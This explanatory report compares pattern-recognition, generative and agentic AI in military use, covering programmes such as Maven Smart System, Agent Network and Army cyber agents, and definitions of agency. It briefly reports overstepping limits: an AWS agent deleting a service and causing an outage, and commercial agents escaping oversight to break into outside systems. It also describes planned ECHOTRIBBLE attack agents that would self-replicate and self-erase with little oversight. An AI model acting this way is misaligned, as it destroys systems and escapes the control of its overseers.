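# How agentic AI differs from generative and pattern-recognition AI in military use

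## Three kinds of AI in military service

Armed forces use three kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), which differ in what they produce and how much they do on a single instruction. Pattern-recognition AI is a trained model that maps an input, such as an aerial photograph, to a label, score or location. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code in response to a prompt. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text. Agentic AI systems, or AI agents, receive a goal, choose the steps to reach it, act through other systems and adjust to the results. Most current agents use an LLM for reasoning.

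The three kinds entered service at different times and now run side by side, sometimes within one product. The U.S. Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also used the name Department of War) founded its best-known pattern-recognition programme in 2017. It gave its workforce a text generator in December 2025 and a tool for building agents in March 2026. An officer who supervises a classifier checks an answer, while one who supervises an agent has to check a course of action, parts of which may be over before anyone looks.

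### One launcher, three systems

Suppose a headquarters is looking for a mobile missile launcher, a large truck that is kept hidden in a shed or under trees, drives out to fire and leaves within minutes. The staff have satellite pictures, drone video, radio intercepts and written reports, but too few people to go through them. This is typical of the work armed forces want AI to do.

Staff give a classifier a set of images, and it returns boxes around vehicles, each with a label and a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.82". It processes each image separately and stops after the last one. People choose the images and decide whether a score of 0.82 justifies a closer look. The classifier may mistake a fuel truck for a launcher or miss a launcher under a net, but each mistake affects only one output, and an analyst who opens the image has a chance of seeing it.

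A text generator works on the written material. An officer uploads two days of reports and asks for a summary of all sightings of missile units near a certain river. The model returns a paragraph that may be useful but may also omit a report or include a sighting that no report contains. The model then does nothing until the next prompt. The officer reads the paragraph, decides what to ask next and passes any conclusions to whoever controls the drones.

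The agent's goal is to find the launcher last seen near the river crossing and report its position. It queries the report database and retrieves a sighting from the previous evening. It calculates how far a truck could have driven since then and runs the classifier over new satellite images of that area. The classifier returns two candidates. The agent requests a drone pass over the northern one, and the video shows a timber lorry. It then searches the radio intercepts, finds a transmission close to the southern candidate, and sends that position to the duty officer with its reasons.

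The agent decided on its own to look north first. It also chose what to query, which sensor to request and when the evidence was good enough to report. The staff made those choices themselves when they had only a classifier and a chat tool. The drone that flew north was unavailable to everyone else for half an hour, so the agent had used a shared resource before a person saw any output. Early mistakes also affect later steps. If the evening sighting was a decoy, every later step searched the wrong area, yet the final report may still seem well reasoned. The agent still uses the classifier as a tool, so the classifier's errors remain, and the agent adds its own errors in what it chooses to do and in what order.

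Researchers disagree about how much of this a system must do to count as an "agent", but the same agent can have very different permissions for different tasks. The headquarters might let it search databases freely, require an officer's approval for each drone request, and give it no connection to the units that fire. Understanding a military programme therefore requires knowing what the system may start by itself and what a person must approve, not just that it is called an agent. For several of the programmes below, part of this information is not public.

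### Command and control, the kill chain and decision support

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. It includes the staff work and networks through which a commander learns what is happening and tells units what to do.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine divides it into six steps. For the launcher, "find" is the first detection, "fix" establishes an exact position, and "track" keeps that position current while the truck moves. "Target" is choosing a weapon and approving a strike, "engage" is the strike itself, and "assess" is checking whether it worked. A classifier helps mainly with finding and tracking, while an agent can run through several steps in a row because the result of each step is the input for the next.

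A decision support system informs or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon presents its targeting agents as decision support. That label does not fully fit the launcher case, where the agent did not decide to strike but did send a drone.

### What is in use and what is planned

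Official announcements about military AI often describe plans in the present tense, so it helps to establish how far each programme has progressed before describing its features.

| Programme | Kind of AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Pattern recognition, with text generation and agents added | In use, including in combat |
| GenAI.mil | Text generation | In use for unclassified work |
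| Agent Designer | Agents that users build for themselves | In use for unclassified work |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and targeting | Launched in June; extent of use not public |
| Task Force Lexington | Agents for cyber operations | In use under supervision |
| Project Griffin | Agents that defend networks | Contract awards due in October |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Agents that attack networks | In development |

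### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes MSS from Project Maven, the wider 2017 programme that also supplies the recognition models. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and is still the main contractor.

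Pattern recognition came first. Computer-vision models search satellite images and live drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts review and validate the labels. The satellite company Maxar collects so much imagery that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of it, its chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022. MSS places the detections on a map together with other information, which at U.S. Central Command came from 179 sources in 2024. When a user selects a detection, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available strike assets. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface.

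The machine detects and ranks possible targets. A person validates the label and orders the strike, at least in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. The most quoted evidence that this saves staff comes from exercises that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using MSS, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war, and a headcount doesn't show how often the cell was wrong.

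Text generation and agents came later, through a Palantir software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe Maven Threads, which lets users analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which offers interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. MSS therefore combines all three kinds of AI, and an officer may move from a classifier's box to an agent's recommendation on one screen. The officer can check the box against the picture, but to check the recommendation, they need to know which data the agent used and which it left out.

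The evidence for the agent part of MSS is thinner than for the rest, and comes mostly from a vendor's documents and demonstrations. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed features that the company still had to build. The actions that agents in MSS may start by themselves during an operation are not public. The underlying model is also uncertain. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude has powered the LLM functions, and press reports describe its use through MSS in the war in Iran. Its future in MSS came into doubt in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and a federal judge found that designation illegal in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s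 enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). CSIS could not establish which other companies' models, if any, would become available in MSS.

The platform as a whole is widely used. According to a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the U.S. campaign against Iran had begun. The Pentagon wants MSS to be a core part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its long-running effort to connect the sensors and headquarters of all its services and its main allies.

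CSIS lists NATO members among the users of MSS, and in 2025 NATO bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. Britain has been building its own equivalent. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set 2027 as the date for a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. A month earlier, the British Army had tested Asgard, a prototype that uses AI to find and strike targets faster, at an exercise in Estonia. Neither has an operational record like that of MSS, because the targeting web was a plan and Asgard was a trial.

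### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial generative AI. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is open to three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported. The products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Department of War counted more than 1.6 million users in the portal's first six months. In September, a Pentagon official said that over two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

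In its basic form, GenAI.mil only generates text, and only when a user types a prompt. The user then decides what to do with the resulting draft or summary.

China's armed forces are also interested in this kind of tool. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's openly available Llama model that they had adapted to answer military questions. ChatBIT was a research project, and there is no public information on whether any unit uses it. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI comes from research papers and procurement notices, which are better evidence of the army's goals than of its current capabilities.

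Agent Designer moved GenAI.mil beyond chat in March 2026. A user describes a task in ordinary language, without programming, and the software builds an agent for it. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and can be passed between team members. The examples were office work: writing after-action reports, drafting memos based on images and analyzing financial data. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026), Google's vice president for federal business, added drafting award submissions and dividing a large project into a checklist with dates.

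In less than five weeks, users built more than 103,000 agents and ran them in 1.1 million sessions, according to an official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person. Each agent averaged about eleven sessions, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, many others must have had very little use. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later Google-sponsored page on Defense One, gives a total of more than half a million agents. These figures show enthusiasm, but they are a poor measure of how much autonomous work the Pentagon has handed over, because an assistant that fills in the same report template every Friday counts as much as one that plans its own steps.

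Users start these agents and are supposed to review each draft before submitting it. How often they do so is not public, nor is a full list of the systems that agents may change as well as read. Which systems agents may change matters more than how many agents there are. Breaking Defense cites a civilian case in which Kiro, an agent at Amazon Web Services, was reportedly assigned to upgrade a software service, deleted the service to start again, and caused a 13-hour outage. It did not need permission to delete the service. A text generator might have recommended the deletion, but an engineer would have had to carry it out.

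### Agent Network

Agent Network brings agents into targeting. The Department of War first listed it in January 2026 as one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects", with a remit "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It launched on 25 June. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project together with the U.S. commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The two companies named are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm whose software coordinates agents.

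The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, also lists predictive targeting and operational planning among the tasks the agents perform under human supervision.

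Unlike a chat tool, the system scans without an officer having to ask a question. In the launcher case, the agents would already be searching when the first sighting arrived, and the commander would initially see the problem as a short list of options. The system may start searching and drafting options by itself, but a person must approve whatever follows. An agent can therefore determine which targets a commander considers, even if it does not select one. The announcement does not make clear whether an agent may redirect a sensor to improve an option, or whether a commander sees the options that the agents discarded.

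The description of Agent Network also narrowed between January and June. "Kill chain execution" is broader than decision support, and the Pentagon has not explained whether the change reflects a design decision or just the project's current stage. The launch text says Agent Network "will be subject to" evaluation during development and fielding, so testing was still to come. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents. Without published test results or an account of where the system runs, it is safest to regard Agent Network as a project that has started but whose operational value is still unknown.

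Secrecy will make that hard to change. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run advanced models on its classified networks. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that such AI may enter through plugins, workflows and agents without being procured as a weapon, even though it affects the use of force. Outsiders then depend on official statements, anonymous remarks and fragments of congressional hearings. A Chinese university has obvious reasons to dwell on the faults of American programmes, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, similarly complains that the public lacks even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

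### Army Cyber Command

The U.S. Army's agents in cyberspace are the clearest case of military agents that act on live systems. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's computer networks and attacks those of adversaries, set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Pentagon's network for intruders every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost. An earlier plan for the command, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, foresaw "semi-autonomous digital agents" by 2033. The Army does not define that phrase precisely enough for an exact comparison, but agents are working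 on the network years before the command expected them.

The agents train in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. Human operators check their work and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the real network. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that the task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. The head of the command, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that none of them had strayed as some commercial agents did in 2026, when they escaped human oversight and broke into outside organisations' systems. His assurance is the only public evidence of this. He also said the intention was to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

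Officially, the agents may do nothing unsupervised today. Eubank said that all work was "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person takes part in each decision. The practice appears to be looser. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, and that each machine team checks in with its human team daily. A governance board decides for each task whether an agent may go on to work without a human. A daily check is a real control, but an agent can take many steps in a day. Eubank gave the example of work that took an analytic support officer six months and an agent two days. Having a person approve every step would remove most of that gain. Eubank did not give the error rate for either the officer or the agent.

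Two further programmes would go beyond this arrangement. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a planned set of agents that would take in data from the Army's network sensors and execute defensive actions automatically. The Army received more than 100 proposals and in October was about to announce two winners. In its solicitation, the Army asks for a complete audit trail of every action, according to DefenseScoop. This would let a person reconstruct what an agent did, but not stop the action beforehand. An Army official also worried that attackers could target the agents, since a vulnerable agent inside the network would give them another way in.

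The other programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is for attack. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), Biddle obtained documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to possible contractors. They call for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to neutralise targets, which could mean temporarily disabling a threat or deleting it. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article, describes software that would move from device to device through a foreign network, copy itself in versions adapted to each machine, and erase itself at the end. The Army could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, after which the software "must operate with minimal human oversight". The command did not answer questions about safeguards.

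ECHOTRIBBLE is a request to industry, and nothing shows that such an agent exists. The request calls for agents that report back as little as possible, since transmissions would give them away. Unlike the supervised agents of Task Force Lexington, they therefore could not get approval partway through an operation. People would exercise nearly all their control before release, as with a mine or a homing torpedo, except that this weapon would choose its own route and could reach computers that nobody had considered.

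The Army is also reconsidering how much approval its defensive agents need. After a wargame with technology executives about a conflict in the Pacific, officials began discussing a "risk continuum" policy that would allow agents more autonomy in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Under such a policy, the same agent might need a person's consent for an action in peacetime but be able to take it alone in wartime.

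## What counts as an agent

The Pentagon uses the word "agent" both for an assistant that fills in a weekly report and for software that hunts intruders on a live network. Computer scientists struggled to define the word long before armed forces adopted it. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is for AI researchers. They accepted that people could build useful systems without settling the definition, but warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Recent researchers mostly treat agency as a matter of degree and look at how much a system does on its own and in what respects.

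### The four faculties

Wooldridge and Jennings proposed four properties that a system must have, at minimum, to count as an agent. An autonomous system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. A reactive system perceives its surroundings and responds in time to changes in them. A pro-active system also takes the initiative in pursuing a goal, and a system with social ability communicates with other agents and possibly with people.

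A classifier has little of any of these properties. It labels images without help, but labelling is its only action, and it doesn't control when it does this or which image it labels. When connected to live video, it responds to change by drawing a box around each new vehicle. However, it takes no initiative. If cloud hides half the area where the missile launcher might be, the classifier labels the cloudy images and stops, whereas a pro-active system would look for radar images of the same ground. It communicates only by passing its result to a screen or another program.

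A text generator has much more social ability than a classifier because it converses in ordinary language, but otherwise it is hardly an improvement. It perceives only the prompt, so it can't respond to a sighting that arrives a minute after its answer until somebody prompts it again. It may write a sensible plan for finding the launcher, but it carries out none of it. Both kinds of system therefore have no pro-activeness, the ability that the launcher agent shows most clearly. Without being told to, the agent calculated how far the truck could have driven, and it turned to the radio intercepts when the drone found a timber lorry.

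Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) build on the same four faculties in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They consider a system agentic when it pursues an assigned goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on its environment without a human intermediary, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. They exclude rule-based systems, classical machine learning, and text generators that answer a single prompt and retain nothing.

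The four faculties are easy to meet, as Wooldridge and Jennings knew. They quote another researcher's example of a light switch, which can coherently be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is absurd because a simpler, mechanical one is enough. Talk of goals and beliefs becomes useful when a system is too complex for a mechanical explanation to be practical. This test is helpful, but its result depends partly on the observer. An engineer with the manual can explain a homing missile by its circuits, while the crew of the target ship will find it more useful to assume that the missile wants to hit them.

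### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a dividing line altogether. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
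- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or look far ahead.

A literature review is one example of how systems can be more or less agentic. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses what to read, follows up references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant and may not be able to.

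Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that people have to turn the system's output into real effects. ChatGPT-3.5, which only generates text, scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3, one level higher on every scale except generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2. It is more autonomous than the Claude agent but less general, so the scores don't give a single ranking from least to most agentic.

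These scores are judgements, and another rater could easily differ by a level. For example, a 3 for goal complexity requires the ability to break a complex goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. Each score applies to a particular deployment, so the same model gets a different profile when someone connects it to new tools. This matters for any force that approves a model once and then keeps adding connections.

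### What companies mean by the word

CSIS's *Lost in Definition* (2026) compares how leading technology firms and consultancies define agents. The definitions vary on seven features: whether the system acts autonomously, needs an LLM, learns from feedback, keeps a memory, plans by dividing its task, collaborates with people or other systems, and perceives its environment. Autonomy is the only feature that all the companies require, and they disagree about what it involves. IBM and Amazon Web Services describe a range of agents, the simplest of which follow strict rules. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that a model that writes a sonnet on request is already a rudimentary agent.

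Under McKinsey's standard, everyone who typed a prompt into GenAI.mil was using a simple agent from the first day. The portal had no agents under OpenAI's stricter standard until Agent Designer was introduced, and it may not have had many even then.

CSIS expects this vagueness to harm procurement. If a buyer issues a tender for "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system must do, suppliers can nominally meet the requirement with very different products. The buyer may receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than anyone realised. Suppliers have reasons to overstate or understate what their products can do, since calling basic automation an agent raises its price and calling a powerful tool-using system an assistant avoids scrutiny.

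Confused definitions also make testing harder. No standard test can suit both a short script and a system that runs a whole planning process, and evaluators who do not know which they have cannot tell which safety case or legal review applies. CSIS documents the confusion well but does not describe a military purchase that went wrong because of it. The harm is therefore still a prediction, though a plausible one, because a buyer who cannot explain how two products differ is unlikely to buy the right one.

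### Where agency is located

CSIS traces part of the confusion to three philosophical views of agency, which lead evaluators to focus on different things. On the internalist view, agency belongs to the technical system itself and the risk lies in the model, so evaluators run benchmarks and robustness tests. On the embodied view, agency lies in the interaction between a system and its surroundings, which leads to field trials and limits on where a vehicle may operate. On the relational view, agency arises from technology, people and institutions together.

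An internalist evaluator of the launcher agent would measure how often the model chooses the right database. An evaluator with the embodied view would run the search in bad weather and against decoys. One with the relational view would find out whether the duty officer still reads reports that the agent left out, and which unit went without the drone for half an hour.

CSIS considers the relational view the best overall framework for defence, because armed forces will mostly place agents inside staffs and command structures. Its fear is that a headquarters will install a "simple planning assistant" and discover later that officers debate their options less and no longer know who answers for a flawed plan. To bring such effects to light before a system enters service, CSIS proposes a classification with six headings. Applied to the launcher agent, they work as follows:

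- **Position in the workflow:** whether the system generates options, routes information or executes decisions. The launcher agent gathers evidence and sends a position to the duty officer.
- **Delegated authority:** what it may start by itself and what needs a person's approval. Here the line might fall between database searches and drone requests.
- **Teaming:** whether it works with people, with other agents or with both. Here it works with one officer and uses a classifier as a tool.
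- **Accountability:** who is responsible when it acts. If the drone flight was a waste, that could be the officer who set the goal, the headquarters that granted access or the developer.
- **Temporal scope:** how earlier design and workflow choices shape its output. Someone decided, perhaps months ago, which databases it could search.
- **Human practice:** which routines it disrupts. Analysts who used to read every report may begin to read only those that the agent cites.

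### The case against the relational view

Testing how an agent changes a headquarters is much harder than testing a model. A laboratory can run a model through the same thousand tasks twice and compare the results. Testing a headquarters takes real officers, a long exercise and a similar staff working without the agent, and the findings may not apply to the next headquarters. CSIS recommends "organizational uplift studies" of decision quality, tempo and accountability, but does not explain how to conduct one.

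Work by Richard and colleagues suggests that this gap will be difficult to fill. They extracted 240 testing practices from military and related documents and identified the assumptions behind them, including that a human operator can effectively control the system. They concluded that agents make this assumption harder to rely on, but did not assess how to restore confidence in it. Because the assumption concerns the operator and the system together, the evidence would have to come from experiments with people, which their collection of practices did not include.

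A relational classification is similarly difficult to use in contracts. A supplier can promise that its software will request approval before it sends a drone, but not that junior officers will feel free to question the software, since that depends on the customer. The classification can also become outdated when a headquarters reorganises, even if the code has not changed.

If agency belongs to a whole arrangement of people and machines, each participant can blame another when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* discusses a civilian case in which an agent makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The company that deployed the agent could have prevented the loss by requiring approval for purchases, the user by declining to delegate them, and the airline by insisting on a person's consent. CSIS wants its accountability heading to settle such disputes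 in advance, but filling it in may be the hardest part of the exercise.

CSIS recommends using all three views, because the other two remain useful for benchmarks and for certifying vehicles. Some of its six headings are harder to verify than others. A contract can list which databases an agent may read and which actions need approval, and a tester can check that the software respects the list, but changes in human practice can be seen only once the system is in use. A buyer who has time for only one heading should choose delegated authority, because it is easy to verify and limits what the system can do if something else goes wrong.

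### Hard cases

A drone that follows a fixed list of waypoints is barely an agent, even if it can fly for hours with nobody at the controls. Under the definitions in *JDP 0-30.2*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, such a drone is "automated" because it follows predefined rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. *JDP 0-30.2* reserves "autonomous" for a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among several courses of action. It also warns that manufacturers often call their products autonomous when the British military would consider them automated.

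The ministry later withdrew the publication. Watts told Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the definition set a very high, possibly unattainable bar and differed from those many other states used. The definition was too narrow for autonomous weapons because it excluded nearly every weapon that picks its own targets, but it fairly describes an LLM agent, which receives a goal in ordinary language and chooses among ways to reach it. The ministry also expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable, though individual actions might not be. British documents that use the old definition may therefore mean by "autonomous" roughly what people now mean by "agentic".

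The Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles, is a harder case because it covers the kill chain from detection to assessment. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the radar-guided gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The Navy first installed it in 1980, decades before LLMs. In automatic mode Phalanx is autonomous and extremely reactive, but its engineers fixed the goal and the order of the steps, and it cannot try another approach if the usual one fails. A thermostat also acts, checks the result and acts again, so this loop alone is not enough to make a system highly agentic.

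Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, differ in who makes the decision to attack. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and destroys them. Nobody has to choose the individual radar, so people settle less in advance with Harpy than with Phalanx, which waits for threats to come to the ship. The smaller Mini Harpy can also home in on radars but adds a camera and a person in the loop, according to Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

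A test in Ukraine shows how simple an autonomous weapon's task can be. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that, two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died. If the manufacturer's account is accurate, the drones killed without a person in the loop and needed hardly any planning to do so.

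Chatbots that can search the web or a database raise the opposite problem, because they may plan a good deal and change almost nothing. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and other applications in which an LLM does not control the workflow. By that standard, a chatbot that looks something up once and answers is still a text generator. One that checks the results for gaps and keeps searching until it has enough information is close to the automatic literature review that Chan and colleagues describe. But it still has only what OpenAI calls data tools, which retrieve information, and no action tools, which send messages or alter records. OpenAI's *Building agents* is stricter, and counts a system as an agent if it takes action through other systems but not if it only answers questions.

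Anthropic's *Building effective agents* provides the clearest test of whether a product sold as an agent is actually a scripted workflow. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the order in which models and tools run, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and chooses the tools. A product that translates foreign reports every night, summarises them and emails the summary to staff may use an LLM at every stage and still be a workflow. A buyer can check by removing something the product expects, such as one of its databases. A script will stop or leave a gap in its output, while an agent should at least try another way to complete the task.

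Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents but calls both "agentic systems", so the supplier of the nightly summary could truthfully use that label. The workflow may also be the better purchase. Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, because workflows are more predictable, while agents cost more and their errors can compound.

The last case is an LLM agent that only drafts plans. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical one that receives a campaign objective and produces options for commanders over a long planning cycle. It divides the work among three further agents, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. It stores earlier options, and when the enemy moves or the weather changes, it revises its priorities without being asked. This system scores high on three of the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues list, but low on directness of impact,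 because people must carry out its plans before they have any effect.

Whether the planner fully meets Richard and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as its environment. If the environment is the campaign, the planner affects it only through people. If it includes the headquarters' databases and the other agents, the planner acts on it directly all day. The broader reading is more useful in practice, because a planner that has dropped an option unnoticed has already affected the campaign, even though people gave every order.

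### Autonomy without agency, and the reverse

The hard cases show that autonomy and agency are different properties, though military debate often treats them as one. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, Phalanx can fire without human involvement, but it pursues one narrow goal by a fixed method. The planning agent breaks a broad goal into parts, delegates them and revises its priorities, but it never fires a weapon. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, Phalanx would probably score about 4 for autonomy, 1 or 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, while the planning agent would score roughly 3, 4 and 3. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction with factory robots, which they call highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots affect only the product in front of them.

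This seems to conflict with Wooldridge and Jennings, who made autonomy one of the four faculties, and with the companies, all of which require it. The conflict arises because the word is used in two senses. In one sense, autonomy is the freedom to choose the next step, and every agent needs some of it. In the debate about weapons, "autonomous" refers to attacking without further human intervention, even if the weapon has little to work out. Scales of autonomy are usually closer to this second sense, because they measure supervision. The British ministry's scale has five levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Such a scale is useful for describing Phalanx, but it may not show how much of the thinking a closely supervised AI planner has taken over.

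A system can also have both properties, as ECHOTRIBBLE would if the Army ever built it.

The table below compares typical examples of the three kinds of AI. "State" is the information a system carries over from one step or task to the next.

| | Pattern-recognition AI | Generative AI | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor data that people or other software select | A prompt and any documents the user attaches | A goal, followed by whatever the agent looks up or its tools return |
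| Output | A label, score or location | Text, an image or code | A series of actions, often with a report at the end |
| Goal | The same for every input, fixed in training | New with each prompt and complete after one response | A person assigns it, and the agent works out the steps |
| Duration | One calculation, often a fraction of a second | One response, usually seconds or minutes | Many steps, from minutes to days, or continuous operation |
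| State | Usually none between inputs | Usually the current conversation | Results and plans within a task, and often memory across tasks |
| Effect on the world | None until a person or program uses the result | None until a person or program uses the result | Direct, within its permissions: queries, messages, sensor requests, changes to data |

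## How an agent plans, acts, remembers and checks its own work

A large language model turns text into more text, whether in a chat window or inside an agent. It cannot search a database or move a drone by itself. In an agent, ordinary software around the model reads its output, carries out any request it finds there and feeds the result back as new text. The same model can therefore serve as a text generator or drive an agent.

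### The parts and the loop

Richard and colleagues describe a generic seven-part agent for command and control. They drew it from the literature on agents and do not present it as the design of any fielded system.

| Part | Role | In the launcher search |
|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | Carries goals in and recommendations out, and lets a person watch and override | The duty officer's screen |
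| Orchestrator | Runs the control loop, splits up tasks and passes some to other agents | The program that calls the model after each result |
| Model | Interprets, reasons and selects the next action | An LLM |
| Memory and data | Hold the current context, notes from earlier sessions and searchable collections | Notes from earlier watches, the report database |
| Tools | Connect the agent to sensors and other systems | Database search, classifier, drone request |
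| Environment | Contains the networks, places and people that the agent draws on or affects | The headquarters, the roads, the enemy |
| Delegated agents | Work on parts of the task | None at first |

The orchestrator, which software companies often call a harness, runs these parts in a loop:

```
read the goal, the permissions and any stored state
plan the first step
repeat:
    call a tool
    observe the result
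    evaluate: did the step work, and is the goal reached?
    if the goal is reached, the budget is spent
       or a person must decide: report and stop
    otherwise: revise the plan
```

A classifier or a text generator does not run this loop of planning, acting, remembering and checking. In an agent, the model plans and does much of the evaluation, and programmers write the rest as conventional code. If that code limits the agent to 50 steps, the limit applies regardless of what the model writes.

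Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which the model receives an error message when a tool crashes and can decide to try again. A broken database connection therefore doesn't have to end the search, but the duty officer may never learn that it broke.

### Planning

An agent begins planning by splitting its goal into smaller tasks, which is called task decomposition. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It might set sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Older planning software could do this only with goals and conditions that programmers had listed beforehand. An LLM agent can also accept a new goal in plain language halfway through an operation, such as finding which of several trucks carries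 a hostage. Davidovic's cases are hypothetical and modelled on Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril. She notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice has an LLM agent at its core.

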